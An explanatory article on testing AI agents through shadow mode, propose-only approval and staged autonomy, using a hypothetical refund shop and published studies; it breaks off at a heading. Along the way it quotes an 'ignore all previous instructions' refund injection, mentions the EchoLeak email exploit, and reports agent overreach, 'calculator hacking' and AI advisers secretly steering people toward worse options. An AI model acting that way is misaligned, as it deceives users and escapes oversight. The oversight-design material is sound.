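# Shadow deployment and staged autonomy as evidence for trusting AI agents

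## What are shadow mode, propose-only operation and staged autonomy?

Shadow mode, propose-only operation and staged autonomy are ways of introducing an AI agent to real work before its operator lets it act alone. In shadow mode the agent receives real inputs and records what it would do, but its decisions have no effect. In propose-only operation the agent suggests each action, and a person must approve it before it takes effect. In staged autonomy the operator lets the agent act without approval in stages, each allowing more than the last and each granted only if evidence from the previous stage supports it. An operator uses these arrangements to learn how an agent behaves while limiting the harm it can do.

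The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. The advice accompanies *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance the agency wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* similarly recommends human oversight of sensitive or irreversible actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". Deciding what should produce that confidence is harder, because shadow mode, propose-only operation and staged autonomy each yield a different kind of evidence.

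### Agents, permissions and action classes

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending a message, running a command or paying a refund. Most current agents rely on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents as working in a loop of acting on their environment and observing the outcome. Each action can therefore change what the agent has to deal with next. In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that a minor error early in a chain of actions can grow into a high-impact action later.

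A permission is the authority to take a certain kind of action. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies, distinguishes this authority from autonomy, which it defines as how far an agent chooses its own way to pursue an objective without human direction in real time. The playbook sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and recommends that technical controls enforce the limits. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a user who types an order to ignore all previous instructions and refund $1,000. That message might get the agent to break a written rule in its instructions, but a payment system that rejects any refund above $500 would still block the refund.

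An action class is a group of similar actions. The operator grants permission and counts evidence separately for each class. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The same criteria can be used to sort the uses of a single tool into action classes.

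A hypothetical online shop illustrates these terms. It receives 10,000 refund requests a month, each for up to $500. Staff read each request, check the order and the delivery record, and then pay or refuse. The shop wants an agent to do this work and gives it tools to look up orders, write to customers and issue payments. Looking up an order is one action class, since it changes nothing. Refunding $20 for a parcel that the courier has recorded as lost belongs in another. Refunding $450 for a coat that the customer describes as faulty needs its own class, since the proof is weaker and the possible loss larger. Refusals also need their own class, because a wrong refusal costs the shop nothing on the day and so a spending limit will not catch it. If every request were for $500, an unrestricted agent that paid each one once could lose the shop at most $5 million a month.

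### The ladder from shadow mode to wide autonomy

In shadow mode, the shop's staff still decide every request, and only their decisions reach customers. The agent reads the same requests and logs the decisions it would have made. Its mistakes don't harm customers, and the shop loses only the cost of running the agent. The shop gains a record of what the agent and a person each decided on the same real cases. It can use this record to calculate an agreement rate, the share of cases in which the two decisions match.

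Shadow mode still carries some risk, because the agent reads private data and text written by strangers. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a crafted email could expose sensitive data without any action by the user. An operator who wants a true shadow run must therefore disconnect every tool that can send, pay or change something, rather than just ask the agent not to use them.

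In propose-only operation, the agent suggests actions and a person decides whether they take effect. For example, the agent might suggest a refund of $38 for a lost parcel, which a member of staff approves, edits or rejects. Unlike in shadow mode, a bad proposal harms the shop or the customer if the reviewer misses it. Propose-only operation also provides evidence that a shadow run lacks, namely the reviewer's verdict on each proposal and the real consequences of those approved. The consequences of rejected proposals remain unknown. The results also depend on both the agent and the reviewer, so a low rate of bad refunds might reflect a good agent or a vigilant reviewer.

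A bounded grant is permission to act without prior approval within set limits on action type, value, volume or time. The shop might let the agent pay refunds of up to $50 for parcels that the courier has recorded as lost, to a maximum of 100 refunds a day, and send everything else to staff. Within those limits, the agent decides on each refund and pays it immediately. People find errors only afterwards, but the limits cap the loss at $5,000 a day. The shop now sees the results of decisions that no reviewer has filtered, including customers' replies, repeat claims and failed payments.

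The shop remains responsible for the errors. In February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable for advice its customer service chatbot had invented, as Bozhinov (2026) recounts in the essay *Human-in-the-Loop*. The World Economic Forum likewise says that the "deployment owner", whoever puts the agent to work in a particular workflow, is accountable for the outcomes. It recommends starting with work where errors have small, reversible consequences.

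Under wide autonomy, the agent decides nearly all requests up to $500, while staff handle exceptions and check a sample. Errors still harm the shop and its customers, but one fault can now repeat across hundreds of cases before anyone notices. The new evidence at this stage concerns rare events and the effects of scale. For instance, fraudsters have more reason to learn which stories persuade an agent that can pay $500 than one that can pay only $50.

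Staged autonomy arranges such grants in order from narrow to wide. The agent moves to a wider grant only when a written condition, called a gate, is met, and it is demoted to a narrower one if results worsen or circumstances change. Different tasks can be at different stages. For example, the shop could let the agent look up orders freely, pay small refunds under a bounded grant and propose large ones, while its refusals stay in shadow mode.

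### Origins in software releases

Software engineers developed a similar sequence for new versions of their programs. Istio, a tool for managing traffic between software services, can send a copy of live traffic to a second version of a service, outside the path that serves users. Its documentation calls this "traffic mirroring" or "shadowing". Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running large services, calls it teeing. The new version answers the copied requests, and the system discards those answers, though engineers may first compare them with the ones users received.

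A canary release goes further and exposes some users to the new version. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes a slow rollout to a small subset of users before everyone else. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives but gets only 5% of the traffic, so the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. In the refund shop, a 5% share is 500 requests a month, so an agent that decided a fifth of its cases wrongly would mishandle 100 requests instead of the 2,000 it would mishandle with a full release. Google warns that an engineer who watches only the overall rate may not be able to tell that 1% from ordinary background errors, so the shop would need separate counts for the agent's cases and the staff's.

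The analogy with agents is imperfect in two ways. Engineers can end a bad canary release by sending users back to the old version, but a refund an agent has paid stays paid until someone recovers it. Also, a canary group may be a random sample of users, and if so it should resemble the rest, whereas a bounded grant usually selects simple, low-value cases on purpose. An agent's success with $20 lost parcels is weak evidence about $450 disputes, so operators have reason to count each action class separately.

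Terms vary between companies. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to automated workflows on the company's software platform, starts with report-only operation and then moves to a "staged" mode, in which people preview the changes a workflow would make. That mode resembles shadow mode, but GitHub reserves the term "shadow evaluation" for a later step, in which the workflow makes real changes to a disposable copy of the system. Direct changes to the live system come last.

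Shadow mode is unrelated to "shadow AI", which the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Spotlight artificial intelligence in the workplace* defines as the use of AI tools within an organisation without formal approval, governance or visibility from IT and security teams. That document cites a 2025 survey by the technology company WalkMe in which 78% of employees admitted to using unapproved AI tools. In shadow mode, by contrast, the operator approves the agent, sets it up and records everything it does.

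### Autonomy as a design choice

The ladder depends on an operator being able to restrict a capable agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues at length that this is possible. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and describes five levels based on the role left to the user.

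| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks with the agent, and can take over its work |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and acts |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or a consequential action needs consent |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the activity logs and can only shut the agent off |

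The essay bases its argument on a thought experiment about one agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and a fixed task, which is to write a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States. It describes how that agent would work at each of the five levels. The agent's capability is the same at every level, so its level of autonomy must be a separate decision. The essay also separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out intentions. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has less agency and more autonomy than one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback.

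This separation is less clear in the essay's proposal for measuring autonomy. In an "assisted evaluation", testers first run the agent alone, then add user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. An agent that reaches the threshold with no help counts as level 5, a result that depends heavily on capability. The procedure is better understood as finding how much autonomy an agent's performance could support, which leaves the operator free to grant less. Read this way, it is consistent with the claim that autonomy is a design choice. Staged autonomy relies on that claim, because the shop must be free not to let the agent pay refunds alone, even after a strong test score.

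The five levels and the ladder only partly overlap. Propose-only operation is stricter than level 4, where the agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action. A bounded grant that sends larger refunds to staff is closer to that level. The five levels don't cover shadow mode, because they describe the user's role in work the agent carries out, and an agent in shadow mode carries out none. The essay also notes that an approval step may change little in practice. An agent that could earn revenue after one simple approval would pose similar risks to one that needed no approval.

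### The central problem

The safest stages provide the least evidence about what happens when the agent acts. In shadow mode, the staff's decision determines what happens next. Suppose the staff pay a customer's request that the agent would have refused. The customer leaves satisfied. The log records the agent's decision, but the shop never learns whether a refusal would have led to a complaint, a dispute with the customer's bank or a second, more persuasive request. Shadow mode provides even less evidence about work that takes several steps. When the agent tries to issue a payment, the payment system returns no real reply, so any later steps depend on a simulated one.

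Engineers have run into this limit with mirrored traffic. Google cautions that mirroring, which it calls teeing, does not adequately identify risk in systems that keep a memory of earlier requests. If the old and new versions share a cache of recent answers, for example, the copied requests make the cache look more effective than it is. GitHub considers previews too weak for testing how a workflow handles simultaneous events, duplicates or access rights. The agent in the refund shop might judge two requests correctly in the log and still refund the same order twice when both arrive together. A disposable copy of the payment system could expose that fault, but it would contain no real customers, and according to the World Economic Forum's playbook, test environments cannot fully replicate the complexity of live operation.

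An operator therefore has to accept some real errors to learn what consequences the agent's errors have. Evidence from the lower rungs can reduce the number it has to accept, and the limits on a grant control how much damage they do. The shop's first bounded grant limits losses from wrongly paid refunds to $5,000 a day.

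## What can a shadow run measure?

A shadow run shows how an agent behaves on real requests, including what it decides, how long it takes and which rules it tries to break. When the agent's decision differs from the staff's, the operator can only estimate how the agent's decision would have turned out.

### The procedure

The operator first writes down which results would be good enough. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), a proposal for testing systems that choose a workflow for each AI task, suggests limits such as a minimum success rate, a maximum delay and a maximum cost per success. An operator who chooses these limits after seeing the results may pick ones the agent happens to meet.

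Next, the shop's software sends the agent a copy of each refund request when it reaches the staff, along with the order and delivery records as they stand at that moment. If the agent reads the request a day later, the records may already show that the staff paid the refund. Operators can instead replay stored cases, which is faster but makes it harder to keep later information out. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that maintain computer services, warns that replay "retains hindsight", whereas shadow mode deals with incidents as they happen.

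The operator must also block side effects. The shop gives the refund agent read-only access to orders and replaces the payment and messaging tools with stand-ins that log each call and return a plausible reply. Read-only access can still cause problems if the copied traffic overloads a database that the staff also use. *FIRE* (2026) describes how engineers isolated such experiments in a recommendation service, which is not a language-model agent. The test versions processed billions of replayed requests a day and crashed more than 200,000 times in 90 days, without directly affecting the machines that served users.

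Stand-ins make the test less realistic, especially in long tasks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem using about 120,000 records of a coding agent's work for OpenAI employees. A second language model invented the tools' replies, and a third tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. At first, the third model mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool replies and read-only network services.

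For each request, the log needs the time, the input, the agent's intended action and the action the staff took. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) gives a simple example from software that chooses between outside service providers. Its log lists the provider in use at each moment beside the one the shadow system would have chosen. An agent's log should also identify the versions of its model, instructions and tools, because otherwise the shop may not know which version of the agent it tested.

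The shop then compares the two decisions on each request. It has to define a match in advance, because the agreement rate depends on whether a $38 refund counts as matching a $40 one.

Finally, experienced staff judge the disagreements without knowing which decision was the agent's. The shop can show them both decisions in random order, after removing names and any wording that would identify the agent. It should include some cases on which the agent and the staff agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. Alternatively, the judge can decide each case before seeing either answer. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) used this method for 60 synthetic records of workplace tasks, on the grounds that a reviewer who starts from a model's answer tends to stay close to it. The same reviewer later settled the disagreements after reading the model's reasons, and found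 errors in the human labels too. This second review was not blind, so it may have been biased toward either side.

A language model can do the judging more cheaply, but the choice of judge may change the result. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several scoring methods on the same 2,160 attempts at tasks from an agent benchmark. A language-model judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of attempts, so a judge's consistency doesn't show that its verdicts are correct.

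### Direct observations

The shop can measure some things without judging outcomes. The log records what each decision cost, how long it took and whether the agent produced a tool call that the software could read. It also records attempts to break a rule. If the agent tries to pay $700 when the limit is $500, it has failed on that request even though the stand-in paid nothing. The shop can also count unfamiliar inputs, such as a request in a new language or a photograph in a format the agent cannot open.

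These measurements can be enough to reject an agent. Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, replayed 880 recorded decisions from a home-care scheduling system that chooses which caregivers to contact for each open shift. Wang wanted to replace the language model making these decisions, GPT-5.4-nano, with a smaller and cheaper one. One candidate, which had received no training for the task, failed to produce a usable tool call in 23% of cases. A second, trained on the system's past decisions, failed in 12%. Wang could rule out both without judging the quality of their decisions. A third candidate, a larger model with the same training, had no such failures and took a median of 2.9 seconds per decision, against 7.1 for the existing model.

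Even direct measurements depend on test conditions. Wang cautions that the mix of requests and the reuse of stored computation could change cost and delay in live service.

### Agreement and correctness

It is harder to establish whether a $450 refund would have been right, since that depends on the state of the coat and the honesty of the customer. Operators usually rely on people to judge this. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 practitioners with deployed systems and interviewed 20 teams, and found that 74% of the agents depended primarily on human evaluation.

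People make mistakes, so an agent can agree with them and be wrong. Suppose every refund request has one right answer, the staff find it 95% of the time, and the agent agrees with them on 92% of requests. If all the staff's errors fall among the disagreements, the agent is right on 97% of requests, which is better than the staff. If the errors all fall among the agreements, it is right on only 87%. An agent that always agreed with the staff would be right on 95%, because it would copy every mistake.

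In Wang's results, the best new model agreed with 91.3% of the old model's recorded decisions and disagreed with the other 77. A professional scheduler judged those 77 cases without knowing which model had made which decision, and preferred the new model's decision in 48 and the old model's in 29. A score based on agreement alone would have counted all 48 as errors.

The scheduler's labels also showed a weakness in the new model, which approved 27.3% of the caregivers the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 19.9% for the old model. The two models had looked similar when judged against the old model's recorded rejections. The new model approved 23.2% of those caregivers, and the old model approved 21.8% when Wang ran it again. Measured by the scheduler's labels, the new model was still slightly more accurate overall (88.8% against 86.6%) because it wrongly rejected far fewer caregivers.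 All these labels came from one scheduler, and another might have judged some caregivers differently.

An operator also needs to know how consistent the existing process is. When Wang reran 150 recorded prompts through the old model, it repeated its earlier decision only 72.7% of the time. The refund shop could run a similar check by having two members of staff decide the same 500 requests separately. If they agree on 90%, an agent that matches each of them on 92% is as close to the staff as they are to each other.

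Some disagreements reflect different standards or local knowledge. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant for a university's security analysts. The assistant labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. The analysts knew, for instance, that students on that network often set up private connections that would look suspicious elsewhere. They could see the assistant's drafts, so this was not a shadow run, but a shadow log would contain the same kind of mismatch.

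### The missing outcomes

Real outcomes are better evidence than opinions, but a shadow run provides them only for the decisions that the staff made. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 requests in shadow mode and agrees with the staff on 9,200 of them (92%). Of these shared decisions, 9,016 (98%) turn out well, meaning that no valid complaint, fraud or repeat claim follows. On the other 800 requests, the staff acted on a different decision, so we don't know how the agent's would have turned out.

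The agent's true success rate could be anywhere from 9,016 out of 10,000 (about 90.2%), if all 800 untried decisions would have gone badly, to 9,816 out of 10,000 (about 98.2%), if they would all have gone well. A longer run would not narrow this range, because its width is the disagreement rate. Calculating the range also requires assuming that a shared decision would have turned out the same way if the agent had carried it out.

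The shop can choose an estimate within the range by asking its blind judges about the disagreements. If they prefer the agent's decision in 500 of the 800 cases, and the shop counts those as successes, the estimate is 95.2%. Five percentage points of that estimate depend on the judges' opinions.

### Estimating one policy from another's records

Statisticians have a more formal method for this problem, called off-policy evaluation. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the method uses records of one policy to estimate how well another would have done. Its basic formula is the importance-weighted estimator:

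V = (1/n) × Σᵢ [p(aᵢ | xᵢ) ÷ q(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

- V is the estimated average result if the agent had made every decision.
- n is the number of logged requests, and Σᵢ means adding up the terms for all of them.
- xᵢ is the information available about request i.
- aᵢ is the action that the staff took on it.
- rᵢ is the result, here 1 if the action turned out well and 0 if it did not.
- q(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the staff take that action, given that information.
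- p(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the agent would take it.

The ratio of p to q gives more weight to actions that the agent favours and the staff seldom take. For example, staff might pay 800 of 1,000 similar requests and refuse the other 200, depending only on who is at work that day. The agent would refuse all 1,000. Each payment gets a weight of 0 ÷ 0.8, or 0, and each refusal a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. If 180 of the 200 refusals turned out well, the agent's estimated success rate is 180 × 5 ÷ 1,000, or 90%.

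Now suppose the staff never refuse such requests. The log contains 1,000 payments, none of which the agent would have made, so every weight is zero and the estimate is zero, regardless of how refusals would have turned out. The method works only if q is above zero for every action the agent might take. It is also unreliable when q is very small. If the staff refuse one request in 1,000, that refusal gets a weight of 1,000, and its outcome alone determines whether the estimate is 0% or 100%.

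The same failure occurs in the earlier example if the agent and the staff each follow fixed rules. Every agreement then has a weight of 1 and every disagreement a weight of 0, so the formula gives 90.2%, the bottom of the possible range. A common variant, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, gives 98%, near the top, because dividing this way amounts to assuming that the 800 untried decisions would have gone as well as the rest.

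Information missing from the log causes a different error. If staff refuse to pay some customers after a suspicious but unlogged phone call, those customers differ from the ones they paid. The estimator treats the two groups as alike, so its answer is biased.

The shop could fill the gap by following the agent's decision in a random 5% of the disagreements, which would give it about 40 real outcomes for every 800 disagreements. But the agent's decisions would then affect customers, so this would be a small, bounded grant of autonomy rather than a shadow run. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) reports a larger step of this kind, in which a customer-support system went into live service and completed 45% of sessions without an operator. Two controlled experiments compared the system with existing workflows.

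### Published tests at Amazon and OpenAI

Perhaps the closest published example to a live shadow run of a business agent involves appeals by blocked online sellers. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Du, Li and Huang (2026) describe a system that two of them worked on at Amazon. A first reviewer has already rejected each appeal, and a more senior reviewer examines it again. The system uses a language model to predict whether the senior reviewer will reinstate the seller or uphold the rejection, and it can also ask for more information.

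The system began processing appeals in real time on 17 January 2026, alongside the human review. Over four weeks it matched the second reviewer in 132 of 136 cases, or 97.1%. It recommended reinstatement 47 times, and the reviewer agreed every time. Du and colleagues attribute the mismatches to reviewers using internal tools that the model lacked, and say the system asked for more information in such cases. Their results for each type of decision imply that this explanation fits three of the four mismatches. In the fourth, the reviewer reinstated a seller whom the system would have kept blocked.

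The perfect record on reinstatements is encouraging, since a wrongly reinstated seller could harm customers. But it covers only 47 cases, and the system's decision counted as correct whenever it matched the reviewer's, even if both were wrong. The paper also doesn't report whether reviewers could see the system's output, which might have influenced them.

Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. In each test, they kept the start of a conversation and had a model that was not yet in use write the next reply, which made this a replay rather than a live shadow run. They predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then compared those predictions with the rates they later measured in live conversations. They also ran the test retrospectively for earlier models.

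When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. It predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it beat the assumption that rates would stay the same as the previous model's in only 11 of the 20 categories, and it did no better on average. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The researchers traced most of that error to differences between the test system and the live one, and little of it to changes in what users asked. An operator who uses crude stand-ins to block side effects could therefore misjudge even how often an agent misbehaves.

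### Coverage

A month of shadow running may be useless for judging how an agent handles rare requests, even if it is ample for common ones. Coverage is the extent to which a run includes each type of case the agent would handle under the proposed grant. It is a better test of whether the run was long enough than the number of days or total cases. The table divides the shop's 10,000 requests into three hypothetical types, with the same totals as before.

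| Type of request | Requests | Agent and staff agreed | Agreed and turned out well | Possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost parcel, up to $50 | 6,000 | 5,900 | 5,850 | 97.5% to 99.2% |
| Damaged goods, up to $200 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,620 | 87.3% to 97.3% |
| Faulty goods, over $200 | 1,000 | 600 | 546 | 54.6% to 94.6% |

The overall agreement rate is 92%, but the rate for expensive faulty goods is only 60%. The run might justify giving the agent limited autonomy over lost parcels, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the agent succeeds with the expensive requests. *MetaRoute-Bench* recommends reporting results separately for each type of task because a policy can help with research tasks and harm document work while its average looks good. The number of cases needed for each type depends on how rare and how costly its errors are.

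Some types of request may be missing altogether. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists several that old records leave out, including requests that users never submitted because the system was slow and difficult work that operators sent elsewhere. A live shadow run can have the same gaps. If a supervisor removes suspected fraud before the software copies the requests, the agent never receives those cases.

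In Wang's replay, only 880 of the 1,604 cases set aside for testing had prompts short enough for the new model to process as Wang had set it up. The agreement rate of 91.3% therefore does not apply to the longest cases, which may also be the most complicated.

A shadow run without alarms can also be misleading. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a shadow test of an automatic checker that looks for fabricated content in an agent's output. On the first day, the checker raised a false alarm over star ratings that were legitimately repetitive, and the developers corrected the rule. It then raised no alarms for 26 days. This is good evidence that false alarms had become uncommon, but it cannot show that the checker would catch a real fabrication.

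Operators can add rare cases from old records or write artificial ones, though neither fully replaces live experience. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* points out that production records overrepresent problems that somebody noticed and wrote down, and that deliberately created faults differ from gradual or overlapping ones. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million. When the refund shop writes its first bounded grant, it can have staff keep handling any type of request that the shadow run barely covered.

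## What does human approval of an agent's proposals show?

Human approval of a proposal is good evidence about the agent only if the reviewer would have rejected a bad one. A low rejection rate can mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer is inattentive. Unlike a shadow run, however, propose-only operation shows how approved actions turn out, including some that staff would not have chosen themselves.

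### Outcomes and corrections

Suppose the refund agent moves from shadow mode to propose-only operation and makes 10,000 proposals in a month. Reviewers approve 9,700 of them unchanged, and 9,466 of those turn out well. The other 300 never take effect as proposed, so the agent's own success rate could be anywhere from 94.7%, if all 300 would have gone badly, to 97.7%, if all would have gone well. The shadow run left a wider range, from 90.2% to 98.2%.

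The shop also gains a record of corrections. When a reviewer cuts a proposed refund from $38 to $34 because the customer kept one item, the log records the agent's error and its size. Developers can use these corrections to improve the agent's instructions, and the shop can use the correction rate to help decide whether to give the agent more autonomy.

If staff approve every proposal without reading it, the shop is unknowingly running an unsupervised agent. The outcomes still show how the agent performs, because nobody is filtering its decisions. The rejection rate, however, is no longer evidence about the agent, because it would be zero whatever the agent proposed. An operator may rely on it anyway because rejections are known immediately, while a fraudulent claim may come to light months later or never.

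### Approval rates and permission settings

Much of the data on approvals comes from coding agents, which write software and ask permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, each of which asks them to allow a single action. They reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents.

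Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the 97% approval rate is not proof that users are careless. The two rates are also not directly comparable, because a developer may reject a safe plan just to get a different design. Still, the plan figure shows that users do object when the agent gives them something substantial to judge.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as one allowing anything written in Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. The approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users still receive.

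### The tester study

Anthropic also measured how often people stop a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%.

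Anthropic gave the same commands to its auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks any it rates as risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of those, and they stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed. The share of commands that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

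Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose by approving a bad command, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The decline over a session comes from comparing different testers, because each saw only one dangerous command.

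The comparison with the classifier is incomplete because Anthropic's article does not report how many safe commands each would have blocked. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The software developer Simon Willison points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

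Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion, though more weakly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

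People can do much better than 13.6%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

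Several differences could explain the gap. Bad actions were common in Yan's experiment, the session was short, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Participants also blocked 79% of attempts to announce publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of unrequested calls to the airport to confirm a flight. Some may have welcomed the call. Reviewer sensitivity, the share of truly bad proposals that a reviewer rejects, therefore depends on the kind of action and on what counts as bad.

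### Correcting for missed errors

An operator who knows the reviewers' sensitivity can estimate how many bad proposals the agent made:

h = r ÷ s

- h is the share of all proposals that are truly harmful.
- r is the share that reviewers reject as harmful.
- s is reviewer sensitivity.

If reviewers reject 0.2% of proposals as harmful and catch 13.6% of the harmful ones, the true rate of harmful proposals is 0.002 ÷ 0.136, or about 1.5%. In a month of 10,000 proposals, reviewers would reject 20 as harmful. The estimate implies that the agent made about 147 harmful proposals and reviewers approved about 127 of them.

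The table shows what the same 20 rejections would imply at other levels of sensitivity.

| Reviewer sensitivity | Harmful proposals made | Harmful proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (a perfect reviewer) | 20 | 0 |
| 59.6% (Yan's participants approving every action) | 34 | 14 |
| 17% (Anthropic's testers early in a session) | 118 | 98 |
| 13.6% (all of Anthropic's testers) | 147 | 127 |
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts) | 400 | 380 |

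The 1.5% estimate assumes that the shop's reviewers are as sensitive as Anthropic's testers, and that the agent's real errors are as easy to spot as the planted commands. If the real errors are subtler, the true rate is higher. The estimate also assumes that reviewers are equally sensitive to all harmful proposals, although they may catch forged receipts and duplicate claims at different rates. Because monthly counts vary by chance, a count of 20 is consistent with a long-run average of roughly 12 to 31 such rejections a month, which would put the true rate anywhere from 0.9% to 2.3%.

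The formula further assumes that every rejected proposal really was harmful. If reviewers also reject a share f of harmless proposals by mistake, the formula becomes:

h = (r − f) ÷ (s − f)

If reviewers mistakenly rejected just 0.1% of harmless proposals, the estimate would halve to about 0.7%. The shop's experienced staff can easily check for such mistakes by re-examining the 20 rejected proposals, but finding the harmful proposals among the other 9,980 is much more work.

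### Automation bias

Reviewers may miss errors even when they read every proposal because of automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. A reviewer who reads "refuse: the photograph shows no fault" before looking at the photograph may judge the photograph differently from one who looks at it first.

*Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial of how far an agent's views influence experts. The study came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

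Participants faced four analytical choices, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating cost (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, the agent also had hidden instructions to stay honest and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

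The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other option than if it agreed with them. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. One weakness is that the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick.

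Both options in this trial were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. Working with the agent may have improved the analyses. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it.

The trial shows that approval is not an independent second opinion. In the shop's shadow run, staff decided each request without seeing the agent's answer, so a match meant that two separate judgements agreed. In propose-only operation, seeing the proposal may have led staff to agree with it. A rise from 92% agreement in shadow mode to 97% approval in propose-only operation would therefore not show that the agent had improved.

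Expertise may not protect people from an agent's influence. 凤凰网 reports that in the October trial, neither research experience nor education reliably reduced that influence. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) says that warning people about a biased AI does not make them better at avoiding its effects. However, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 20 professionals in which experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output. Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions.

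Reviewers can also reject good advice, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove that an agent is bad. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of radiologists. Giving radiologists the tool's predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they often overrode its confident predictions.

Users' satisfaction is poor evidence as well. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment with 233 people in which some AI advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. These advisers increased the odds of people preferring that option by a factor of five to eight. In the financial scenarios, more than three-quarters of participants still called them helpful.

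### Trust or habit

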